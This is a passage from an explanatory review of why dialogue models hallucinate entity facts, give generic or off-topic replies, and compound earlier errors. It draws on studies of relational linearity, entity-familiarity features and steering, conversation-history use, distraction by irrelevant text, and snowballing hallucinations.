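Extrinsic-soft errors make up about 45% of the total, averaged over the four methods. So a model that gets the director wrong is most likely to name another director, and a reader who doesn't know the film will find that mistake hard to spot. The detectors that Das and colleagues trained also did worst on extrinsic-soft errors.

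The rates for the rarer kinds are much less certain. A rate of 0.2% would be less than one of the 200 replies, so the percentages can't come from simply counting replies, and the small ones must rest on very few cases. Das and colleagues call intrinsic-hard errors the rarest and infer that the model always tries to learn something from the triples. On average, however, intrinsic-soft errors were slightly rarer (0.9% against 1.0%), so the data don't support this inference.

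An error's category can also hide a second fault. In an example from the annotation form, a speaker who doesn't really know anything about the cricketer Gautam Gambhir and prefers tennis then names him as a favourite player. The supplied path led to the tennis player Venus Williams. The response repeats Gambhir's name in the wrong place, and this also makes the speaker contradict themselves.

### Why the wrong name often fits so well

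Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these errors, one of which involves how models represent names. For each token, a model holds a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Names that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar representations, so a hidden state that makes "Christopher Nolan" probable will also make other film directors more probable to some extent. This would produce many extrinsic-soft errors, although Das and colleagues didn't examine their model's internals to check.

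Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested a more specific version of the idea. For some relations, one simple formula takes a model from its representation of a subject to roughly the right representation of the object:

**ô** = *W***s** + **b**

Here **s** represents the subject, such as a landmark, and **ô** is the predicted representation of the object, such as its country. The matrix *W* and vector **b** are the same for every landmark. If a relation fits this formula well, the model may be able to apply it to a landmark that doesn't exist and still produce a country.

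Lu and colleagues estimated *W* and **b** from three quarters of the known examples of each relation. They then tested how much closer the formula brought subjects to their correct objects in the rest, using the cosine, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. The improvement was about 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.92 for a star's constellation, but only 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

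Next, they asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. Any definite answer counted as a hallucination. One model placed the nonexistent star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius, and another answer put the fictitious Tedoso Hall in the United States. The better a relation fitted the formula, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with a correlation between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model.

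A similar pattern appeared with real subjects. When the relation fitted the formula well, the models' wrong answers were more often real things of the right kind. For example, one model gave Nike as the company that developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera part. When the fit was poor, the wrong answers were more often invented names, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

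These results are correlations across relations, and Lu and colleagues didn't change the formula inside a model to see whether its answers changed. Another explanation is that constellations and countries are easier to guess because there are few of them, while a chief executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues controlled for how concentrated the possible answers were and still found a link, but they accept that they can't fully separate the two explanations. Models also answered more accurately about real subjects when the relation fit better, so the structure that helps a model give the right country may also help it invent one.

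A second proposed mechanism is that models replace rare names with famous ones. Nike and the United States are certainly common in training text, but a few examples don't show how often this happens. There is much better evidence that models do worse on rare entities. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked models about Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, grouped by Wikipedia page views. Bielik-11B, a model trained for Polish, was correct in 6% of its answers about the least viewed tenth and 68% of those about the most viewed tenth. However, page views only roughly indicate how often a name occurs in the training data, and a low score doesn't show whether the model gave a more famous name instead.

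*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that some of the models it tested never declined when asked about people. They always wrote a confident biography, which could be about the wrong person. The paper gives a biography of the wrong person no credit, however fluent it is, because none of its facts are true of the right person.

The third mechanism is losing track of what a pronoun refers to. In one conversation in *Neural Path Hunter*, the first speaker loves Shakespeare, especially *Romeo and Juliet*. The other speaker, a human worker, answers that Kylie Scott wrote the play, probably after following the wrong entry in the graph, which contains a book by Scott called *Play*. The first speaker then asks whether "she" also wrote *Deep*, which is by Scott. GPT-2 replies that she did, and that she also wrote *The Tragedy of King Richard the Third*.

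The reply keeps Scott's pronoun but adds a play by Shakespeare. GPT-2 may have failed to link "she" to Scott. Or it may have linked them correctly, but Shakespeare's name earlier in the conversation made his titles more probable. The reply would look the same in either case, and neither GPT-2 study measured how often pronouns caused such errors.

### Features for known and unknown names

All three mechanisms concern which name a model produces when it answers. A model can also decline to answer, and researchers have looked inside models for the signals that affect whether it does.

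In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, often called features, correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers asked models from Gemma 2, Google's family of small open models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

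For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. The features that best separated the two groups across all four types of entity were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

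To test whether the features affect replies, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden state **x** while the model was running:

**x**ₙₑᵥᵥ = **x** + α**d**

Here **d** is the feature's direction and α sets how strongly it is added. The researchers tested this on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of them. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. When they stopped the model from writing to the unknown-entity direction at all, refusals fell sharply.

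They also found a way that recognizing a name may affect whether the model recalls facts about it. Early layers gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later components called attention heads copy facts about the entity from there to where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity feature increased it.

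The experiments show that pushing along these directions can change a reply, but the pushes were about twice the size of the hidden state, so they may not reproduce what happens in an ordinary conversation. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in the assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* summarises it as a default refusal that features for known entities suppress. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers "Basketball". The model declines the same question about Michael Batkin because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the known-entity features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

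The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. This is only one case, but it could explain other errors in which a model states a plausible but wrong fact about a famous name.

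In the Anthropic experiments, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects appeared only when the researchers raised the features far above their normal levels. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A model can also recognize an entity but have stored wrong facts about it. In the forum post's Arabic tests, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features still worked on this wrong fact.

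### Recognition and refusal come apart

Brzezinka (2026) suggests that recognising a name and acting on that recognition are partly separate in models. Brzezinka trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' hidden states just before each answer. In the largest model from each of four families, the probes separated real entities from invented ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 0.79, so part of the signal may come from how natural a name looks.

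Only one of the four models, Google's Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer any questions. The other three never refused in 1,600 answers each, including 400 about invented entities. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on whether the question is about a person, as well as on whether the model recognizes the name.

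When Brzezinka pushed Gemma-4-12B along the familiarity direction towards "unfamiliar", its refusals on well-known athletes rose from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way lowered refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Random pushes of the same size produced garbled text and no refusals. However, Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes used in the test, 42 in each group, and applied the push throughout the reply, so the result doesn't show what normally determines whether the model refuses.

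Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, had much less success with Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated real entities from fake ones perfectly. One feature was active on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. Pushing the model's activations along the average difference between real and fake entities even increased fabrication. Using a direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%.

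This seems to conflict with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who made the same model decline nearly every question. But Galeone and colleagues used a feature from layer 22 of 26, while Ferrando and colleagues used one from the middle layers and pushed it differently. A feature can track whether a name is real without controlling the reply, so success with one feature is weak evidence that another will work.

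Even when pushing a model's hidden state towards refusal works, it may change only the start of the reply. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used such a push on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and every tested wrong answer was replaced by a reply that opened like a refusal. Only about a third of these replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its hidden state directly, gave the same rate. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. This suggests that the push affects whether the model starts to answer but doesn't change its stored facts.

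The effect of steering also varies with the task. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested steering in 16 models on questions that had no valid answer. At the best steering strength for each model, the average hallucination rate fell by 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in code, but by 0.4 on factual questions, where only four models improved.

A test's instructions also matter. Lu and colleagues told their models to answer with a single short phrase, which leaves little room to explain that a star may not exist. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which uses a knowledge graph to test what current models know about an entity, tells models to say so if they don't know the entity well enough. A model could easily look more prone to inventing facts in the first test than in the second, even if it recognises the same things in both.

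### Contradictions about the speaker

A dialogue system can also get a name or fact wrong when it talks about itself. A chatbot whose persona includes the line "I have a dog" may later say that it has never had a pet. Welleck and colleagues treated this as a problem of logic in their 2019 dataset, Dialogue NLI. They described persona lines and chat messages with triples, like those in a knowledge graph but usually with "I" as the subject, and used the triples to label pairs of sentences as consistent, contradictory or unrelated. A model trained on these pairs could help a chatbot choose replies that fit its persona.

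Self-contradictions also occur without a persona. For the 2021 DECODE dataset, Nie and colleagues had crowd workers continue conversations so that a speaker contradicted something they had said before, and also collected contradictions from conversations between people and chatbots. To detect contradictions, comparing the latest message separately with each of the same speaker's earlier messages worked better on the chatbot conversations than reading the whole conversation at once. A contradiction often depends on a single earlier message, which is easy to miss in a long history.

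These errors likely arise because "I" refers to a different person in each training conversation, with a different job, home town and pet, whereas most documents agree about what Roald Dahl wrote. Unless the persona or the conversation history contains the answer, many replies to "Do you have a dog?" are about equally plausible, so random sampling can produce different answers at different times.

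Evidence on newer models is less direct. *DiaHalu* classes about a third of the hallucinations in its chit-chat as incoherent, but that class covers much more than self-contradiction.

Assistants that speak as AI systems have fewer invented personal details to keep track of, but they still make claims about what they know. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew particular entities. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, although it declined to answer some factual questions about them. An assistant like this could say it knows a film and then, in its next reply, be unable to name the director.

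## Why do dialogue models give replies that do not fit the conversation?

The first neural chatbots often answered "I don't know" or "Me too", whatever the user had said. "Me too" is grammatical and rarely false, but it would suit thousands of other conversations just as well. These chatbots used sequence-to-sequence networks, which take in one piece of text and generate another, and which researchers first built for machine translation. *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015) reported that such a network, trained on conversations and given no rules, could answer many types of question fairly well but might need substantial changes to hold a realistic conversation.

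### Why the likeliest reply is often a dull one

These networks learned to give a high probability to the replies in their training data, and the software then looked for the most probable reply. Suppose the data contain a hundred answers to "What are you doing tonight?", of which five are "I don't know" and the other ninety-five are all different. A network that learned these frequencies perfectly would give "I don't know" a probability of 0.05 and every other answer 0.01. Software that always picks the most probable reply would say "I don't know" every time, although only five people in a hundred did.

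In 2016, Li and colleagues proposed a different score. The usual rule picks the reply *T* with the highest log p(*T*|*S*), where *S* is the context. Their rule picks the reply with the highest

log p(*T*|*S*) − λ log p(*T*)

Here p(*T*) is the probability of the reply regardless of context, and λ sets how heavily the score penalises common replies. The table compares two hypothetical replies, using λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms.

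| Reply | Probability in this context | Probability regardless of context | Usual score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −1.61 |
| Specific | 0.005 | 0.0001 | −5.30 | −0.69 |

The generic reply is four times as likely as the specific one, so it ranks higher on the usual score. But the context only doubles the generic reply's probability, while it multiplies the specific reply's by fifty. The specific reply therefore ranks higher on the new score, as it would for any λ above about 0.3.

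*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) also shows, using Bayes' theorem, that ranking replies by the formula above is the same as ranking them by (1 − λ) log p(*T*|*S*) + λ log p(*S*|*T*). The second term measures how well someone could guess the context from the reply, so it is low for "I don't know", which reveals almost nothing about the context.

If λ is too large, garbled replies can score higher than specific ones. For example, a garbled reply might have a probability of one in 100,000 in this context and one in a billion without it. With λ = 1, it scores 9.2, well above the specific reply's 3.9.

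The networks in this work were trained on likelihood as usual, and the software used the new score only to choose replies. That change alone made the replies more varied, and human judges preferred them. The networks must therefore have already learned some specific replies, which did not appear when the software always chose the most likely one.

### Too many good answers

Translation systems used the same kind of network without producing such empty sentences. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suggested that this is because the correct translations of a sentence all mean much the same thing, whereas good replies to a message can have very different meanings. For example, "having lunch", "watching movies" and "sleeping" are equally good answers to a question about someone's plans.

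To test this, they made translation more like conversation by shuffling the German sentences among some or all of 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, so that the English no longer determined the German. They left everything else unchanged. The table shows the length of each system's output compared with human-written text, and the entropy of its vocabulary, which falls as the output relies on fewer words.

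| Training data | Length, % of human-written text | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 81.3 | 7.92 |
| Translation, intact | 98.9 | 9.98 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 9.81 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 9.66 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 9.39 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 4.46 |

The translations became shorter and less varied as more pairs were shuffled, which supports the explanation. But most of the change came at the highest levels of shuffling. With three quarters of the pairs shuffled, the translations were still closer to normal length than the dialogue system's replies. With all of them shuffled, the English carried no information about the German, which is more extreme than any real conversation. The dialogue system had also trained on only 221,000 examples from film scripts, and the smaller dataset may have made its replies blander. The experiment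 supports the claim Wei and colleagues make, which is only that the number of plausible replies could be one cause.

On this account, extra information helps because it leaves fewer plausible replies. For example, "What are you doing tonight?" has fewer good answers if the speaker has just mentioned theatre tickets. This only works if the model uses what came before.

### How much of the history the models used

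In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) damaged the dialogue history and used perplexity to measure how much worse the models became at predicting the next human reply. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. If shuffling the history hardly raises the perplexity, the model was probably making little use of the original order.

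The experiments compared recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, with small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DailyDialog and Persona Chat contain casual conversation. In MutualFriends, two speakers work out which friend they have in common, and the bAbI conversations are artificial restaurant bookings. The last three columns show the increase in perplexity after each kind of damage.

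| Dataset and model | Normal perplexity | Only the last message kept | Messages shuffled | Words shuffled within each message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, recurrent | 29.65 | 4.76 | 2.54 | 2.82 |
| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | 3.28 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Persona Chat, recurrent | 42.90 | 4.44 | 6.70 | 2.03 |
| Persona Chat, transformer | 40.78 | 1.90 | 1.22 | 0.01 |
| MutualFriends, recurrent | 10.60 | 32.13 | 1.24 | 2.35 |
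| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | 20.11 | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| bAbI, recurrent | 1.06 | 9.14 | 41.21 | 0.25 |
| bAbI, transformer | 1.07 | 4.06 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Jumbling the words in every message hardly affected the transformers. In one example with a recurrent network, a customer asks a shop assistant for a silk coat, and the network replies "How much is it?" whether or not all the words are jumbled.

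Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models leave much of the available information unused. This is fair for casual conversation, but there are large exceptions in the goal-oriented datasets. When only the last message was kept, perplexity in MutualFriends roughly tripled for the transformer and quadrupled for the recurrent network, so these models could use earlier messages when the task depended on them. A weak reaction to altered input is not always a fault either. For example, the words "silk", "coat" and "buy" are enough in any order to prompt a question about the price.

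Much of the history in real conversations with assistants is unnecessary. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three open models full or shortened histories and had GPT-5 judge the replies. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything, and they estimate that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. However, deleting the whole history made the replies much worse, so the criticism that models ignore it no longer holds in general.

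### Replies that repeat the snippet

Another way to narrow the choice of replies is to give the model facts. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017) added external facts to the conversation history to get replies with more content. Human judges found these replies significantly more informative than those of an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model.

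A knowledge snippet can also lead to the opposite failure, in which the reply copies the snippet and ignores the user. Suppose a user asks whether *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* is too frightening for a six-year-old, and the system answers that it is a 1964 fantasy novel by Roald Dahl. The snippet supports the reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question. Most of the uncooperative replies from CTRL, the model that Dziri and colleagues steered towards the snippet's wording, failed in this way.

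Li and colleagues' score would not discourage copying from the snippet. If the context *S* includes the snippet, a sentence copied from it is very probable in context and very improbable otherwise, so it scores well. To detect this copying, a score would have to compare the reply's probability with and without the user's message, keeping the snippet in both cases.

### What users complain about now

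Users of current assistants complain more often about wordy replies or answers to the wrong question than about factual errors. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unsatisfactory replies from a widely used Chinese assistant, starting from conversations in which users had given negative feedback. The three most common faults were verbosity, a mismatch with the user's intent and an incomplete answer, which together made up 63.8% of the cases, while factual errors made up 6.8%.

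These are shares of selected failures, so they don't show how often the assistant fails. Hong and colleagues discarded many conversations and balanced the rest across types of task. The share of factual errors is probably too low, because users can't complain about false statements they haven't noticed.

Seven more recent assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then answered the same requests. A model trained on users' choices between replies judged whether each new answer was satisfactory. It accepted 54.8% of the answers where the original fault was a factual error, 53.1% where it was misread intent and 32.8% where it was verbosity. On a separate test, the judging model agreed with real users' preferences about 77% of the time, or 82% when it had a profile of the user, compared with 83% for human annotators.

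A small American study, *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It analysed 194 ChatGPT conversations that 25 students had chosen to submit with notes on how they went. The students reported that 45 had failed. The most common identified fault, in 15 conversations, was that ChatGPT misinterpreted the request. One student pasted in a quotation for grammatical analysis, with bracketed ellipses marking omissions, and ChatGPT did not treat it as a quotation. Seven conversations contained factual errors, a count that Ojewale and colleagues regard as a minimum because some students had probably noticed only part of what was wrong.

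Users can also fail to notice that a model has misread their request. *Beyond Facts* (2025), which calls such failures "intent hallucination", describes a test that asks a model to evaluate how well a person's response fits an article but leaves out the article. The model should point out that the article is missing. If it writes a fluent evaluation instead, it may look helpful to a user who hasn't noticed the omission.

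### Distraction by irrelevant text

The models of 2019 reacted too little to the conversation history, but newer ones can be distracted by irrelevant parts of it. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to the prompts for problems from 11 test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with an unrelated conversation, and to 48.0 with a misleading passage written to resemble the question.

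The effect of the unrelated conversation varied greatly between tasks. Gemini's score on retail tasks that required tools fell from 74.8 to 40.0, but its score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.3. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. The models also date from 2025. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is not necessarily off topic. Still, nothing in the unrelated conversation should have affected the answers.

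Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens inside a model in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They asked models to continue "The capital of Germany is" after different texts. The table shows the change in the score for "Berlin" before softmax turns scores into probabilities.

| Text placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
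| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A drop of 2.3 in the score of "Berlin" cuts its odds to a tenth, relative to any word whose score stays the same. In this example, an irrelevant remark about computers lowered the score almost as much as a false statement about the capital did.

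The model seems to keep its information about Germany, which Kukreja and colleagues found practically unchanged. But some attention heads copy words such as "computers" to the position where the model predicts the answer, even when nothing suggests those words are needed. The researchers also identified a small group of "intrusion heads", which shift part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then give "Berlin" less support, mainly because they take less from the question.

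Preventing about ten intrusion heads in each model, or 1% of the total, from attending to the added text restored an average of 57% of the accuracy lost across four tasks. It also kept most of the benefit of helpful text. These heads are therefore an important part of the cause, but not all of it. The main analysis used five older open models without assistant training, so the same heads may matter less in a current assistant.

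*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes separate measures for two ways irrelevant text in a prompt could spoil a reply. The first is how much more likely a model is to produce a sentence when the prompt contains it. The second is how much that sentence changes the probability of a different reply, such as the right one.

Training can make a model better at picking out relevant information. When Lee and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B by rewarding correct final answers, its score with a random document in the prompt rose only from 35.7 to 38.1. When they also rewarded it for identifying the helpful information, the score rose to 55.5. With an unrelated conversation in the prompt, however, the extra reward made little difference (40.8 against 39.2).

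Assistants that remember users across conversations can also give irrelevant replies because of what they have stored. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve many entries unrelated to the user's question, and that the model then attends too heavily to them. A note about someone's marathon training might turn up in an answer about tax. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the stored facts by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Their best layout reduced leakage between areas by an average of 8.8% across seven models. The layout of the input therefore contributes to the problem but is far from its only cause.

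### Changes the user has rejected

Sometimes the distracting text is about the task itself. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for the cost of four bags, suggests buying two instead, and then decides against it. The correct answer is still $300, the price of four bags. They tested eight models on 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and tool use. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

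| What the user does | Whole task in one message | Task spread over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| States the task without changes | 91.73 | 55.43 |
| Adds a clarification that changes nothing | – | 51.00 |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.11 | 49.88 |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.21 | 47.37 |

Spreading a task over several messages lowers scores the most, but that is a separate problem. The rejected change lowered scores by another 8.06 points, although it should have had no effect. A harmless clarification lowered them by 4.43 points, so a little over half of the 8.06-point loss may come simply from the extra discussion. The rejected change also lowered scores by 7.52 points when the whole task was in one message, so the confusion doesn't require a long conversation. The models' new errors often contained the rejected content.

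The effect of the rejected change differed considerably between models. On mathematics tasks spread over several messages, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.08% to 37.86%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65.05% with or without it.

Chen and colleagues then trained four models so that each one's answers to the full conversation matched its own answers to a clean statement of the task. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.81 points. This suggests that the models could often do the tasks but had trouble working out what the user had finally asked for.

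Models can also misread short follow-ups. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that models often take these as confirming their assumptions when the user meant to correct them. Suppose an assistant has been discussing Dahl's novel *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and the user adds, "the one with Johnny Depp". The user means the film, but the assistant may carry on about the book.

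A dialogue model can also follow its own earlier replies instead of the user's latest request. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, and the model wrote another version of it instead. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for over-reliance on the model's earlier replies, and it flagged 14.3% of them. The most common kind, with 39 cases, was following an earlier reply instead of the user's new instruction.

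Replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generating new answers eliminated the problem in every case tested. This shows that length alone doesn't cause it. The result is weaker evidence about other causes, because removing the earlier replies also removed anything the model could have carried over from them.

### What remains of the generic reply

Training on instructions and human preferences is probably the main reason dialogue models no longer give "Me too" as a standard answer. But open-ended requests still have many good answers, and a few familiar ones can each be more likely than any of the countless unusual ones. Models may therefore still give replies that are relevant but very similar to each other.

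*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that a single model tends to repeat itself on such requests and that different models produce strikingly similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and the paper describes their answers as forming just two main clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this description after re-analysing the original data and collecting 750 new metaphors from 15 models. It also objects that the original work compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with the similarity of answers to different prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor and a recipe do.

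Human answers to the same prompt are a fairer comparison. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from 23 models were more alike than people's answers in 12 of 13 languages, all except Basque. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. This supports the claim that models' answers are unusually uniform, although a shared writing style could explain part of the similarity even where the ideas differ.

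## How do hallucinations arise and spread as a conversation goes on?

Every reply a dialogue model generates becomes part of the dialogue history, which the model processes again before its next reply. Suppose the system tells a user that J. K. Rowling wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, and the user asks what else the author wrote. The system would naturally reply, "She also wrote the Harry Potter books." This is true of Rowling but useless to someone asking about the author of *Charlie*, so the first error has spoiled the second reply too. The history-corrupted errors that Das and colleagues counted follow this pattern.

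The first error can also come from outside the model. A user may insist on something false, or a search tool may return the wrong page. To decide where the fault lies, it helps to ask whether a careful person given the same input would have made the same mistake. If so, the surrounding system is at fault. If not, the model is at fault, even if the system made the mistake more likely.

### Exposure bias

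In pretraining, the model predicts each token from the tokens that came before it in the training text. If it gives a wrong name a high probability, its penalty goes up, but its next prediction is still based on the right name. In use, a wrong name that the model generates stays in the text, and the model has to continue from it.

This mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to existing text. After one error, the model may be continuing text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further errors more likely. In a conversation, the mismatch extends beyond the current reply, because the history also contains the model's earlier replies.

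Exposure bias was one of Dziri and colleagues' untested explanations for GPT-2's high hallucination rate. It may matter less for current assistants because developers now also train models on replies the models generate themselves, so a model's own text is no longer entirely new to it.

Another explanation assumes the opposite, that text containing an error looks quite familiar to the model. People who write something false usually carry on as if it were true. A writer who thinks Rowling wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* won't switch to Dahl in the next sentence, and a model that has learned this pattern will continue its own errors too. If this is right, practice on its own text won't help the model much unless the training also rewards it for correcting mistakes.

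### What a spreading error costs

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of making an error in each reply, whatever happened earlier. Over ten turns, the expected number of errors is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. Now suppose that the first error raises the chance to 20% for every later turn. The chance of reaching turn *t* without an error is 0.95ᵗ⁻¹, so the chance of an error at turn *t* is

0.05 × 0.95ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.20 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ⁻¹)

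Adding this up over ten turns gives about 0.80 expected errors.

| Turn | Chance that an earlier reply contained an error | Chance of an error at this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 37.0% | 10.5% |

About 40% of conversations contain at least one error whether or not errors spread, because spreading doesn't make the first error more likely. It adds errors only to conversations that already contain one, raising their average from about 1.25 errors to nearly 2.

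The numbers are invented, but they show why spreading is hard to measure. A three-turn test would have to detect a rise from 5% to 6.5%. Errors can also cluster without causing one another. A conversation about an obscure illustrator will probably contain several errors because the model knows little about the subject. Better evidence comes from checking whether the model still makes the later error once the earlier one is removed.

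### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, ran such a check on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (which they call ChatGPT) and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first asked whether a number was prime, and the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 flights and asked whether a series of them linked two cities.

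When a model answered wrongly, it always added a justification. GPT-4, for example, stated that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim in a new session, and GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. They call a false claim a snowballed hallucination if the model rejects it when asked separately.

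ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the original questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 16.6%. In the separate sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these claims. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the claims are closer to semantic illusions than to confabulations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models answering before they explain. Both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. Checking whether a large number is prime takes many sequential steps, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer can't complete the harder cases while computing a single token. The first word is therefore often a guess, and when it is wrong, a coherent continuation has to justify it with false claims.

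The accuracy figures should be read with care because every question in a set had the same right answer, "Yes" for the prime numbers and "No" for the senators and flights. A model that leaned towards the wrong answer could score far below 50%. The right answer to the separate question about a false claim was also "No", so a model that leaned towards "No" would deny that a number was prime and then reject the factor it had offered, without any snowballing. That leaning can't explain the results on the other two sets, where the model wrongly answered "Yes" and then answered "No" when asked about the claim behind its first answer.

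Asking the models to reason before answering gave further evidence. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, they answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed hallucination. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then used the invented flight in its later reasoning. Raising the temperature made little difference.

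Models that reason before answering should therefore avoid many of the errors that begin with an immediate "Yes" or "No". Their reasoning is also generated text, though, so it can still contain the first error. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and the correct one. Such errors are clearly the model's fault, because nobody had misled it and it could reject the false claim.

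These tests all took place within single replies. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models over several turns, using 4,992 six-turn conversations about real images. In the third turn, a scripted user introduces a false premise about the image, for example by treating a cheetah as a leopard. Accuracy collapsed in turns three to five, but recovered considerably in turn six, when the user told the model to look closely at the image again.

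The models had the image throughout, so they can't have lost the information. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false text in the history gradually suppressed the image's influence on the replies. The instruction to look again may also have hinted that something was wrong, which could explain part of the recovery. Because the script introduced the first error, the test measures how well models resist a false history, not how often they create one. The model is still at fault, even though the user misled it, because a careful person would have checked the picture.

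### Error rates from turn to turn

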